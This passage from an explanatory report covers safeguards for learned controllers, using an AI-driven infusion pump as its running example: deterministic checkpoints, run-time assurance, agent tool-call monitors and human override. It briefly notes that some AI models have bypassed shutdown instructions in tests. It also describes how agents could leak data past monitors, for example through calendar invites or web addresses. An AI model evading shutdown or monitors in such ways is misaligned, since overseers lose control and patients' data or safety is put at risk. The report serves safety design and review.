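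Mutuel reported that the command had begun updating its software safety regulation, including the criteria for control and the way it determines the level of rigour, but did not give the new criteria. The briefing also recommended system-theoretic process analysis. For each control action, analysts using this method ask what could go wrong if the action is omitted, taken when it is harmful, taken at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continued too long or stopped too soon. The method covers human actions and accidents in which no component fails, so it could identify the case of the nurse who confirms a rate based on the wrong weight.

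The standard has changed little. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, which the Department of Defense issued on 27 September 2023. Change 1 added provisions on harm to civilians and made minor edits, and none of the listed changes concerned AI or software autonomy. The department sets policy on autonomous weapons separately, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), that directive requires rigorous verification and testing of hardware and software, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force.

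A fuller revision has been under discussion for several years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that the Pentagon's AI office was taking part. The Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if the group recommended one and the department's standardisation council approved it. Mutuel listed AI and machine learning among its topics. But in June 2026 the GlobalSpec catalogue still listed the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the 2012 standard with Change 1, as the current version. A supplement that the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May also refers to MIL-STD-882E. For now, a military programme that wants different control categories for learned software needs formal approval for a tailored version.

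## Deterministic checkpoints

A deterministic checkpoint is a fixed rule outside the learned model, so retraining the model doesn't change it, and the same proposal with the same recorded facts always gets the same answer. On the hospital's pump, the checkpoint would be a short program between the model and the motor.

Deterministic checkpoints differ from several things with similar names or purposes. In machine learning, a "checkpoint" usually means a saved copy of a model's trained values, which lets developers resume training after a crash. In project management, a stage gate is a meeting where managers decide whether a project may enter its next phase. Neither acts on individual doses. A safety classifier does examine individual actions, but it is a learned model that estimates the likelihood of harm, so a board would find it as hard to review as the pump model. A monitor that only records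 actions would log an overdose but not prevent it.

### Conditions for a checkpoint

The basic conditions for a deterministic checkpoint come from computer security. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a user with a legitimate account could write a program to read files above his clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that an expert panel favoured a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must always run, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

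On the pump, the first condition means that every command to the motor must pass through the check. If a technician's laptop can set the motor speed directly, the rule doesn't limit the dose. Anderson allowed exceptions, but any program exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions itself. If the model could write to the memory that holds the doctor's limit, it could tamper with the mechanism by raising the limit. The mechanism must also be small enough for someone to establish that it works correctly in every case, because otherwise a board has no basis for approving it.

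A commercial computer of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system to read and write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the whole operating system counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Teams hired to break into the system succeeded several times. The hospital would repeat the mistake if it put the dose limit inside a large pump-management program and treated that program as the checkpoint.

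Anderson put little weight on break-in attempts as evidence. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but a failed one leaves the system's security unknown, because the result depends on the skill of the attacking team. A board that receives a report of unsuccessful attacks on a checkpoint should still ask to see the code.

A checkpoint also needs a rule for missing information. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system grants access only when it finds a permission, not whenever it finds no prohibition. If the pump's dose history fails to load, the checkpoint can't calculate a total, so it refuses the proposal and the pump goes to its default rate. If a programming mistake made the checkpoint count the missing history as zero, the patient could receive a second full day's dose.

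The reference monitor depends on other protections: correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and sound hardware. For example, even a perfect dose check does not protect a patient who is connected to the wrong pump.

### A dose rule, worked through

Suppose the doctor has set a limit of 100 units of the drug in any 24 hours. The pump started 20 hours ago and has given 92 units. The model now proposes 6 units an hour for the next two hours. The checkpoint adds these 12 units to the 92 and gets 104, so it rejects the proposal. Only 8 units remain for the two hours, so the highest rate the rule permits is 4 units an hour.

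A rule that capped only the hourly rate, at 10 units, would have allowed the proposal. It would also have allowed the same rate in every other hour, and a patient kept at the cap could receive 240 units in a day. Both rules are deterministic, and a programmer could make either one small and tamper-resistant. The board still has to check whether the rule measures what causes the harm, which here is the accumulated dose.

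The limit applies "in any 24 hours" because a count that reset at midnight would let the pump give 100 units late in the evening and another 100 early in the morning. A rolling total prevents this but requires a stored record of the past 24 hours' doses, which the board has to examine along with the rule. In the example, no dose has left the 24-hour window yet because the pump has run for only 20 hours.

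Testing such a rule takes only a few cases around the limit. A tester can propose 4 units an hour and expect acceptance, then propose 4.1 and expect refusal, then delete the dose history and expect refusal again.

The checkpoint could reduce the proposal to 4 units an hour instead of refusing it. That keeps the treatment closer to what the model proposed, but it produces a rate that neither the model nor the doctor proposed. If the model proposed 6 units because it had misread the record, there is no reason to think 4 is right for this patient. Falling back to a rate that a doctor has already approved is easier to defend.

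### Which rules a checkpoint can enforce

Some sensible rules are impossible for any checkpoint to enforce, however well it is built. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. He treated a run as a possibly endless sequence of steps. The mechanism has information only about the steps so far and the one about to happen, not about later steps or what the system would have done in a different run.

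An enforceable policy must therefore judge each run on its own. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must also reject every way the run could continue, because the mechanism has already halted the system and can't wait to see whether later steps would have put things right. The violation must also appear after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) means that the policy accepts the run σ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of that run, this last condition is:

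if P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech and means that some definite bad event never happens.

Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The mechanism only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. It allows any step until then, and any step except sending afterwards. A violation therefore occurs at one definite step, and the mechanism can halt the program just before it.

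If the rule is that every customer who pays must receive the service, no point in the run proves a violation, because a seller who hasn't delivered may still deliver at the next step. A mechanism can block the seller's other actions until the customer has the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

The limit of 100 units is enforceable because one particular command to the motor would violate it. A rule that the patient must eventually receive enough of the drug can't be enforced this way, because there is no definite moment when it is violated. A deadline, such as no more than 30 minutes without the drug, creates that moment, but a mechanism that can only halt things still can't enforce it. Schneider explains that the mechanism would have to stop the clock. Halting the pump in the 29th minute would make matters worse, so the safeguard must be able to deliver the drug itself.

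The result also shows that a system running several checkpoints together obeys all their policies, so a board can review short rules one at a time. A stricter rule also enforces any looser one it implies. A checkpoint that refused every action would satisfy every safety property, so evidence that a checkpoint blocks harm means little without evidence of how much useful work it permits.

### Run-time assurance

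Refusing an action is enough only if the system can safely wait. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. A collision avoidance system then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the event to introduce run-time assurance, which pairs a check with a trusted backup. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but engineers now apply the same design to neural networks.

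One cycle of a typical system runs as follows:

1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the state of the system and predicts where the command would take it.
3. If the predicted state is safe, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the switch sends a command from a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified.

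Engineers call this switching design the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines the switch by a rule that, in slightly simplified notation, reads:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C_S; otherwise u_act = u_b

Here x is the current state, u_des the command the primary controller requests, u_b the backup command, and u_act the command the machine receives. The function φ predicts the state after one time step, and C_S is the set of safe states.

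Most of the difficulty lies in defining the safe set, C_S. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no limit. A state belongs in the safe set only if the controller can also keep the system within its limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in the safe set because it can't stop in time. At a deceleration equal to gravity, a car needs about 330 feet to stop from that speed, and it covers another 73 feet if the monitor takes half a second to react. The switch therefore has to act about 400 feet from the wall, before a passenger would notice anything wrong.

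The pump has the same problem. Suppose its default rate is 1 unit an hour and the model uses its full allowance of 4 units an hour for two hours, bringing the total to exactly 100 after 22 hours without breaking a limit. The earliest doses don't leave the 24-hour window for another two hours, and by then the default rate would take the total to 102. The pump would have to break the limit or stop, which could harm a patient who depends on the drug. To keep the default rate available as a backup, the rule has to hold 2 units in reserve, so the model may use only 6 of the remaining 8 units, or 3 an hour. Two units are enough because after the 24th hour the old doses leave the total faster than the default rate adds to it.

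| Proposed rate for two hours | Total afterwards | Hourly cap of 10 | Limit of 100 in 24 hours | Same limit, with a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units an hour | 98 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 units an hour | 100 | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| 6 units an hour | 104 | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |
| 12 units an hour | 116 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

When engineers can't write down the safe set in advance, they can often describe the backup, such as braking as hard as possible. The monitor then simulates the backup from the predicted state and allows the command if the simulation ends safely. The reserve calculation does this for the pump with simple arithmetic.

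This argument appeals to a board because it doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. The hospital could retrain its model every month without verifying the checkpoint again, which removes one of the main difficulties with reviewing updates. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the machine and fails if the real machine behaves differently enough. They also don't regard run-time assurance as a replacement for some confidence in the primary controller.

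### Standards for aircraft and spacecraft

The standards body ASTM International publishes an aviation standard for this design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that hasn't gone through the usual aviation assurance process, including machine learning and non-deterministic software. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active and presents it as an alternative to assuring such software at design time.

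The standard sets two boundaries. The outer one marks the acceptable limits, and the safeguard has failed if the system crosses it. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the backup takes over. The space between them is the recovery region, where the backup tries to bring the system back. For the pump, the outer boundary would be 100 units and the trigger after 22 hours would be 98. Designers must measure the delays from sensor reading to completed recovery and allow for them when they set the threshold. If they set it too cautiously, false alarms will keep interrupting normal operation, and the system may "chatter", switching rapidly between the model and the backup.

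ASTM also requires the designer to calculate the safeguard's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one backup can recover from it. The system may operate only in those conditions. The hospital's checkpoint can add up doses for any patient, but a patient is outside the coverage if a doctor hasn't set a default rate for them. A board could ask for a list of the covered conditions, which is more informative than a general statement that a safeguard exists.

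European space agencies and industry call a similar arrangement a "safety cage". ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) defines the cage as a set of rules that block every path to a catastrophic state, either by preventing a change or by forcing one. Its example is a lunar lander that uses a learned model to estimate the distance to the surface, which determines when the engines fire. Firing too early wastes fuel, but firing too late destroys the lander. The designers could run a conventional distance calculation alongside the model and compare the two estimates. The conventional estimate is less precise but more dependable, so a fixed rule could give it more weight as the lander descends.

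The handbook's advice on building the cage is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It also warns that switching to the backup can take a system through unsafe states, and it acknowledges that a cage limits what the model can do. The handbook doesn't apply to software in the most critical category.

In their handbook, the space engineers predict that better methods for explaining and verifying models will eventually let some learned functions work without a cage. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, however, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would place as little trust in machine learning as possible, because classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. A board reviewing a system today can leave this disagreement open, since both works recommend a guard for now.

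### Checks on AI agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as send a message or move a robot's arm. The agent's text has no effect until that program carries out the request, so the natural place for a checkpoint is between the request and its execution.

Suppose the hospital has an agent that answers letters. Schneider's rule against sending after reading would stop it from leaking patients' files, but it would also stop almost all its work, because it has to read a letter before it can reply. The hospital could narrow the rule to forbid the agent from sending anything outside the hospital after it has opened a patient's file. The rule would then have to cover every way of sending information out, and a system may contain many, some of them well hidden. An agent that can't send an email might still put a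 patient's name in a calendar invitation or in the address of a web page it requests.

The hospital wants no information about patients to leave the building, but Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. A letter reveals something from a file if the agent would have written a different letter had the file been different, and a monitor observes only the letter the agent did write. The hospital therefore has to use a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless letters.

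When an agent controls a robot, conditions can change after the checkpoint has approved an action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a separate layer that checks each proposed action against written policies, monitors the robot as it carries the action out, and can interrupt the action or roll it back. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during an action, it cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

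The comparison with five other designs is more useful than those totals. Checking before the action worked equally well in all the designs that had policy checks, but the new layer also had a detection rate of 61.3% during execution, compared with zero for the others. The pump also needs checks after approval. If the checkpoint approves 4 units an hour at two o'clock and a nurse gives 5 units by syringe at half past, the patient will have received 105 units by four. A checkpoint that repeats the calculation every minute would catch this, provided the nurse's dose is in the record.

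The 96.2% also shows that a layer can check every action and still misjudge some. Qin and colleagues offer a proof that their layer checks every action, but in their own trials it let through about one unauthorised action in 26. The trials were run in a simulator, so they give little idea of how the system would perform on a real robot. These rates also leave out how many legitimate actions the layer blocked, which a board would need to know. Leaving refusal to the agent still looks worse, since on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark the same work cites, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of hazardous tasks.

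### When a sound rule lets harm through

The cumulative dose rule exists because hourly rates that are harmless by themselves can add up to a dangerous daily dose. Actions that each pass a checkpoint can also be dangerous together when they involve different pumps, drugs or agents. A patient with two pumps could receive 100 units from each, and neither checkpoint would refuse. Two different drugs that both slow breathing could each stay under its own limit and together stop the patient's breathing. One agent might open a patient's file and save a summary in a shared folder, and another, which has never opened a file, might email the summary to an outside address. The designer can deal with each case by keeping one history for the patient or the folder instead of one for each pump or agent, but only if somebody has thought of the combination first.

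A wrong record can defeat this rule, just as the mistyped body weight defeated the limit calculated from it. Suppose 20 of the patient's 92 units were given by syringe on another ward and aren't in the pump's history. The checkpoint adds the proposed 12 units to the recorded 72, gets 84 and passes the proposal, although the true total will be 104. ASTM requires a component that screens the data before the monitor uses it, by checking that values are in range and that separate measurements agree. A range check would accept 72 as an ordinary dose. Comparing the history with the pharmacy's dispensing record might reveal the missing units, as long as the two records don't come from the same entry.

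The problem is harder when the rule depends on something that no simple sensor can measure. A short calculation can determine whether a self-driving car is about to hit a pedestrian, given the positions and speeds of everything on the road. But the car uses machine learning to detect the pedestrian, and if the network misses her, the calculation will fail to flag the collision every time. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a central difficulty for guards in many physical systems. They suggest several partial remedies, including different kinds of perception that are unlikely to make the same mistake, and layers of guards in which a simpler system checks each more complex one, down to a conventional guard at the bottom. Their approach conflicts with the space handbook's advice against guarding one learned model with another, though both would keep machine learning out of the last safeguard.

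Some harms can't be written as rules. A dose of three units an hour may be well within every limit and still be wrong for a patient who has begun to bleed internally. The hospital could add rules about heart rate and falling blood pressure, and each would catch some cases. But if its doctors could write down every condition that makes a dose wrong, the hospital wouldn't need the model. Checkpoints are suitable for limits that people can specify, such as the largest dose anyone should receive.

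### Should fixed rules alone decide?

A vendor of checkpoint software took a much stronger position in an online post in January 2026. It argued that risk estimates are useful for planning, but that when a system is about to act, only a fixed yes-or-no rule should determine whether it can proceed, and that the rule should block anything unclear.

A deterministic checkpoint applies a fixed rule, so it doesn't make the random errors that a learned filter can. If a learned filter wrongly permits one dangerous action in 10,000, and the errors are independent, a system that faces 10,000 dangerous actions has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through. An auditor can also replay each of the checkpoint's decisions from the stored facts.

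However, there is still uncertainty in the dose history, the sensors and the doctor's choice of 100 units, which is an estimate of what this patient can tolerate. A rule with the wrong limit makes the same mistake every time, and 10,000 repetitions don't protect against it. The claim also assumes that refusal is safe. A lunar lander a few hundred feet above the surface can't refuse to act, and a pump that falls back to its default rate too often will undertreat the patient.

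Adding refusals can't break a safety property, so a learned classifier can safely block doses as long as it can't approve one that the fixed rule forbids. The hospital could let a classifier flag unusual proposals, and hold those for a nurse or switch the pump to its default rate. The limit of 100 units would apply even if the classifier were useless. The hospital would have to monitor how often the classifier flags a proposal, because each false alarm leaves a patient on a rate that the doctor approved only for a short wait.

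## Human override and what enforces it

A nurse at the bedside might notice that a patient is bleeding internally while the infusion pump's dose rule still permits the proposed rate. How well the nurse's oversight protects the patient depends on when the nurse can act and what the pump does if nobody responds.

### Five forms of override

A person can override an automated action before it starts, while it is running or after it has finished.

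| Form | When it acts | On the pump | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Before the new rate starts | The nurse confirms each change | The old rate continues |
| Veto within a time limit | Before the new rate starts | The nurse has two minutes to reject a change | The new rate starts |
| Stopping | While the new rate is running | The nurse presses a button that restores the default rate | The new rate continues |
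| Taking over | While the new rate is running | The nurse sets the rate by hand | The new rate continues |
| Reversal afterwards | After the dose | A doctor gives an antidote, if one exists | The harm stands |

Approval and veto can use the same screen, which shows the proposed rate and a button to reject it. If the nurse is busy with another patient and doesn't respond, the system blocks the change when it requires approval, but makes the change when the nurse only has a veto. A supplier might replace approval with a veto to reduce interruptions, which would give the board a different safeguard to review even though the screen would barely change.

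The US military requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to code that affects safety or security, under an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. By contrast, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says humans initiate actions today but describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors can veto or stop an action, but the action goes ahead if that person misses it.

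Stopping a system works only if it has a safe state to stop in. Taking over works only if the person can do the job, and people lose the skill when a machine normally does it. Reversing an action works much better for a bank, which can often return a fraudulent payment, than for a hospital, which can't remove a drug after injecting it.

### What "enforced" means

An enforced override works through a mechanism that the AI system doesn't control. The mechanism can block an action until a person approves it, or end an action even if the system doesn't follow the command to stop.

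Suppose the pump had two stop buttons. The first tells the model to lower the rate. The second signals the motor controller directly, which then stops taking commands from the model and runs the default rate. If the model's computer freezes, only the second button works. Some AI models have bypassed shutdown instructions in tests, so a board can't assume that a model will carry out an order to stop. The conditions for a checkpoint also apply to the second button, which gives little protection if the model can reach the motor by another route or change the stored default rate.

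The designer also has to decide what happens if the mechanism fails. Qin and colleagues built a robot-control layer that halts all actions if it crashes, although they warn that halting can itself cause failures when time is short. The pump's motor controller could run the default rate whenever it loses contact with the approval system.

A supplier that hosts the model can also switch it off remotely, perhaps for good reasons, without knowing which patients depend on it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A hospital might not get those terms from a supplier, but its board can ask who is able to stop the model and what the pump does when the model stops.

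### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that regulators often use interchangeably. Control acts before or during an operation to prevent failure. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A nurse who refuses a dose before the pump delivers it is exercising control, while a hospital that reviews last month's doses is exercising oversight.

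They blur this boundary elsewhere in their work by describing "active oversight", in which a person watches a running system and intervenes, which sounds like control by their first definition. They resolve part of the conflict by saying that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. The distinction is still useful to a board because it separates watching from the power to act. A nurse who can see the infusion rate on a screen at the far end of the ward but can't change it from there has oversight without control.

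The label can also depend on where a reviewer draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector who checks the products of a factory line. The inspector is outside the system if it is defined as the machinery alone, but part of its control if it is defined as the whole factory. They accept either description as long as the documentation states what the inspection is supposed to achieve and how.

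### What an override needs

The nurse needs a signal that something is wrong. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the monitor detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot. By design, it checked for people in only one of four operating modes. A supervisor who relied on that monitor would have received no alert for most of these events.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

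Once an alarm sounds, the nurse has to understand it. "Model output anomalous" gives the nurse little to act on, whereas "new rate is four times the last one; blood pressure falling" helps the nurse decide what to do. Manheim and Homewood argue that people can't meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. The Pentagon's coding instruction partly avoids this problem by putting review and testing before the code goes into use, when reviewers have more time.

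Human override also requires enough time to intervene, however skilled the operator is. A car's fuel injection system, for example, works too fast for anyone to supervise each injection.

The nurse also needs the authority to reject the model's rate. If hospital policy gives that authority only to doctors, the nurse has to find one, which adds to the response time. Even a nurse who has the authority may be reluctant to use it if every rejection requires a written report and approvals don't.

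Finally, the override needs a working actuator, the part that carries out the decision. On the pump, this is the motor controller and its connection to the button. An actuator may also depend on people. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when it detects a fault. This assumes that somebody is there to notice, which is no longer true once a company uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

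### The time test

An override can prevent harm only if the whole response finishes before the harm begins:

t_alarm + t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_harm

Suppose the model sets a dangerous rate that will harm the patient after 180 seconds. The pump takes 20 seconds to raise the alarm. The nurse takes 60 seconds to notice it, 90 to understand the problem and 30 to reach the pump and change the rate. The total is 200 seconds, so the correction comes 20 seconds too late even though the nurse makes no mistakes.

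Having the pump return to its default rate as soon as the alarm sounds, and stay there until someone answers, would help more than a faster nurse would. The patient would then receive the dangerous rate for 20 seconds instead of 200. The nurse would still need another 180 seconds to respond, but the relevant limit would now be how long the patient can safely stay on the default rate. If the doctor has set that limit at 30 minutes, the nurse would respond with 27 minutes to spare.

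| Design | Time at the dangerous rate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rate runs until the nurse acts | 200 seconds | 180 seconds | Too late |
| Default rate from the alarm onwards | 20 seconds | 180 seconds | In time |
| Default rate until the nurse approves the change | None | 180 seconds | In time |

The last design doesn't depend on an alarm, but the nurse has to approve every change. The middle design interrupts the nurse less often but fails if the pump never raises the alarm.

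The test also has to allow for a busy ward. If two pumps raise alarms at the same time, the nurse finishes with the first after 200 seconds and then needs another 120 seconds to understand and correct the second. Without the automatic return to the default rate, the second patient would receive a dangerous rate for 320 seconds.

A board can miss the same failure if it looks only at average response times. A nurse may average 150 seconds against a limit of 180, but if one response in ten takes longer than the limit, one patient in ten is unprotected. The board should look at the slow responses and have the hospital time each one from start to finish. Adding up a slow time for each stage would exaggerate the total, because the same response is rarely slow at every stage.

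### How people use the power to refuse

Hospitals have long used computers that warn doctors about prescriptions. There the computer flags a person's decision, whereas in human override a person rejects the computer's, but in both cases a person has to read a message and judge it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of safety alerts.

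A high dismissal rate doesn't prove carelessness, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that prescribers dismissed 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those dismissals appropriate. The other half are worrying, and frequent false alarms seem to teach people to dismiss useful alerts as well.

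Making an alert hard to dismiss can change what clinicians order, but it can also delay necessary treatment. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work with or without an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians who received the alert dropped the order in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hospital that enforces approval on the pump should expect some harm of this kind and count it.

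Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over better evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The higher figures include help from correct suggestions, so the gaps overstate how much a wrong suggestion damages unaided judgement. Even so, the experts followed wrong suggestions often enough that a board shouldn't accept seniority as proof of independent review.

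A person supervising a machine that rarely fails may not be ready to override it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's software then delayed its response for one second, to prevent braking for false alarms, so the operator was warned about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The operator could have seen Herzberg without a warning, but she had been looking down at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, which left the operator as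 the last safeguard.

AI agents ask for approval far more often than most machines do. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic took this as a sign that people stop paying attention to the prompts. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

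Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) shows that experienced users rely less on approving an agent's actions and more on monitoring them. New users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They still supervised the agent, but its actions now went ahead unless someone stopped them. This matters more for a nurse, who may be unable to undo an action, than for a programmer who can restore yesterday's files. The data come from the company that sells the agent, and they don't show how many harmful actions either group caught.

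### A gate tested without a reviewer

Qin and colleagues tested an approval gate by itself. In a simulated workspace shared by a robot and people, an agent requested medium-risk and high-risk actions, some with a person's approval and some without. The system blocked every unapproved request with the gate in place and none without it. Removing the gate also reduced the system's interception rate for all unauthorised actions from 97.2% to 79.3%.

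The perfect score mainly confirms that the code worked, because the software's task was to block requests that lacked approval and the comparison system had no gate. The researchers point out that the test involved no human judgement, since they drew the approvals at random. The gate would still score 100% if a reviewer approved requests by tossing a coin. The result is evidence that the software enforces the reviewer's decisions, but the hospital would need separate evidence about the nurse's judgement.

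### Article 14 and Directive 3000.09

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

| | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
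|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems, but not military ones | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Understanding | Overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias | Trained operators can readily understand the controls and see the system's status |
| Power to act | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system in a safe state | Switch functions on and off by clear procedures |
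| Time to act | No figure | No figure, but operators of supervised weapons must be able to end an attack before unacceptable damage |

Article 14 comes closer to listing what an override needs. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. Qin and colleagues present their approval gate as the part of their design that meets Article 14, but a gate can give overseers only the power to intervene.

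The directive permits autonomous weapons, subject to review, and defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If a weapon can't keep an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or request operator input before continuing. Like the pump's default rate, this requirement applies even if no operator has noticed the problem. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

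One exemption from that senior review covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. The exemption exists because such attacks leave no time for deliberation, but they also give an operator the least time to intervene. A safety review board that sees "operator-supervised" in a data package should ask how many seconds the operator would have during the heaviest attack the weapon might face.

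Both sets of rules are changing. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, the White House memorandum ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the memorandum could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons, and dates it to 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September 2026. A board should therefore confirm which edition applies before it relies on the 2023 wording. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is a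 stronger promise than the 2023 directive makes.

### Does human oversight mostly shift blame?

Some critics think the human in these designs is mainly there to take responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the occupants. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control, and the company that designed the system escapes it.

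The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their growing complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one several months before the crash. The operator was partly to blame, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But people who watch a reliable machine for hours tend to stop watching closely, and Uber could have planned for that.

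Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that giving a person the job of approving decisions a computer has already made puts "a veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. They add that such a reviewer can make a system less useful or even harmful. They conclude that a developer has to show that human review works in the particular system, not that human review is futile.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Most of these experiments didn't test safety overrides, so the results apply only loosely here, but they suggest giving the nurse the decisions that nurses make better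 than the model does.

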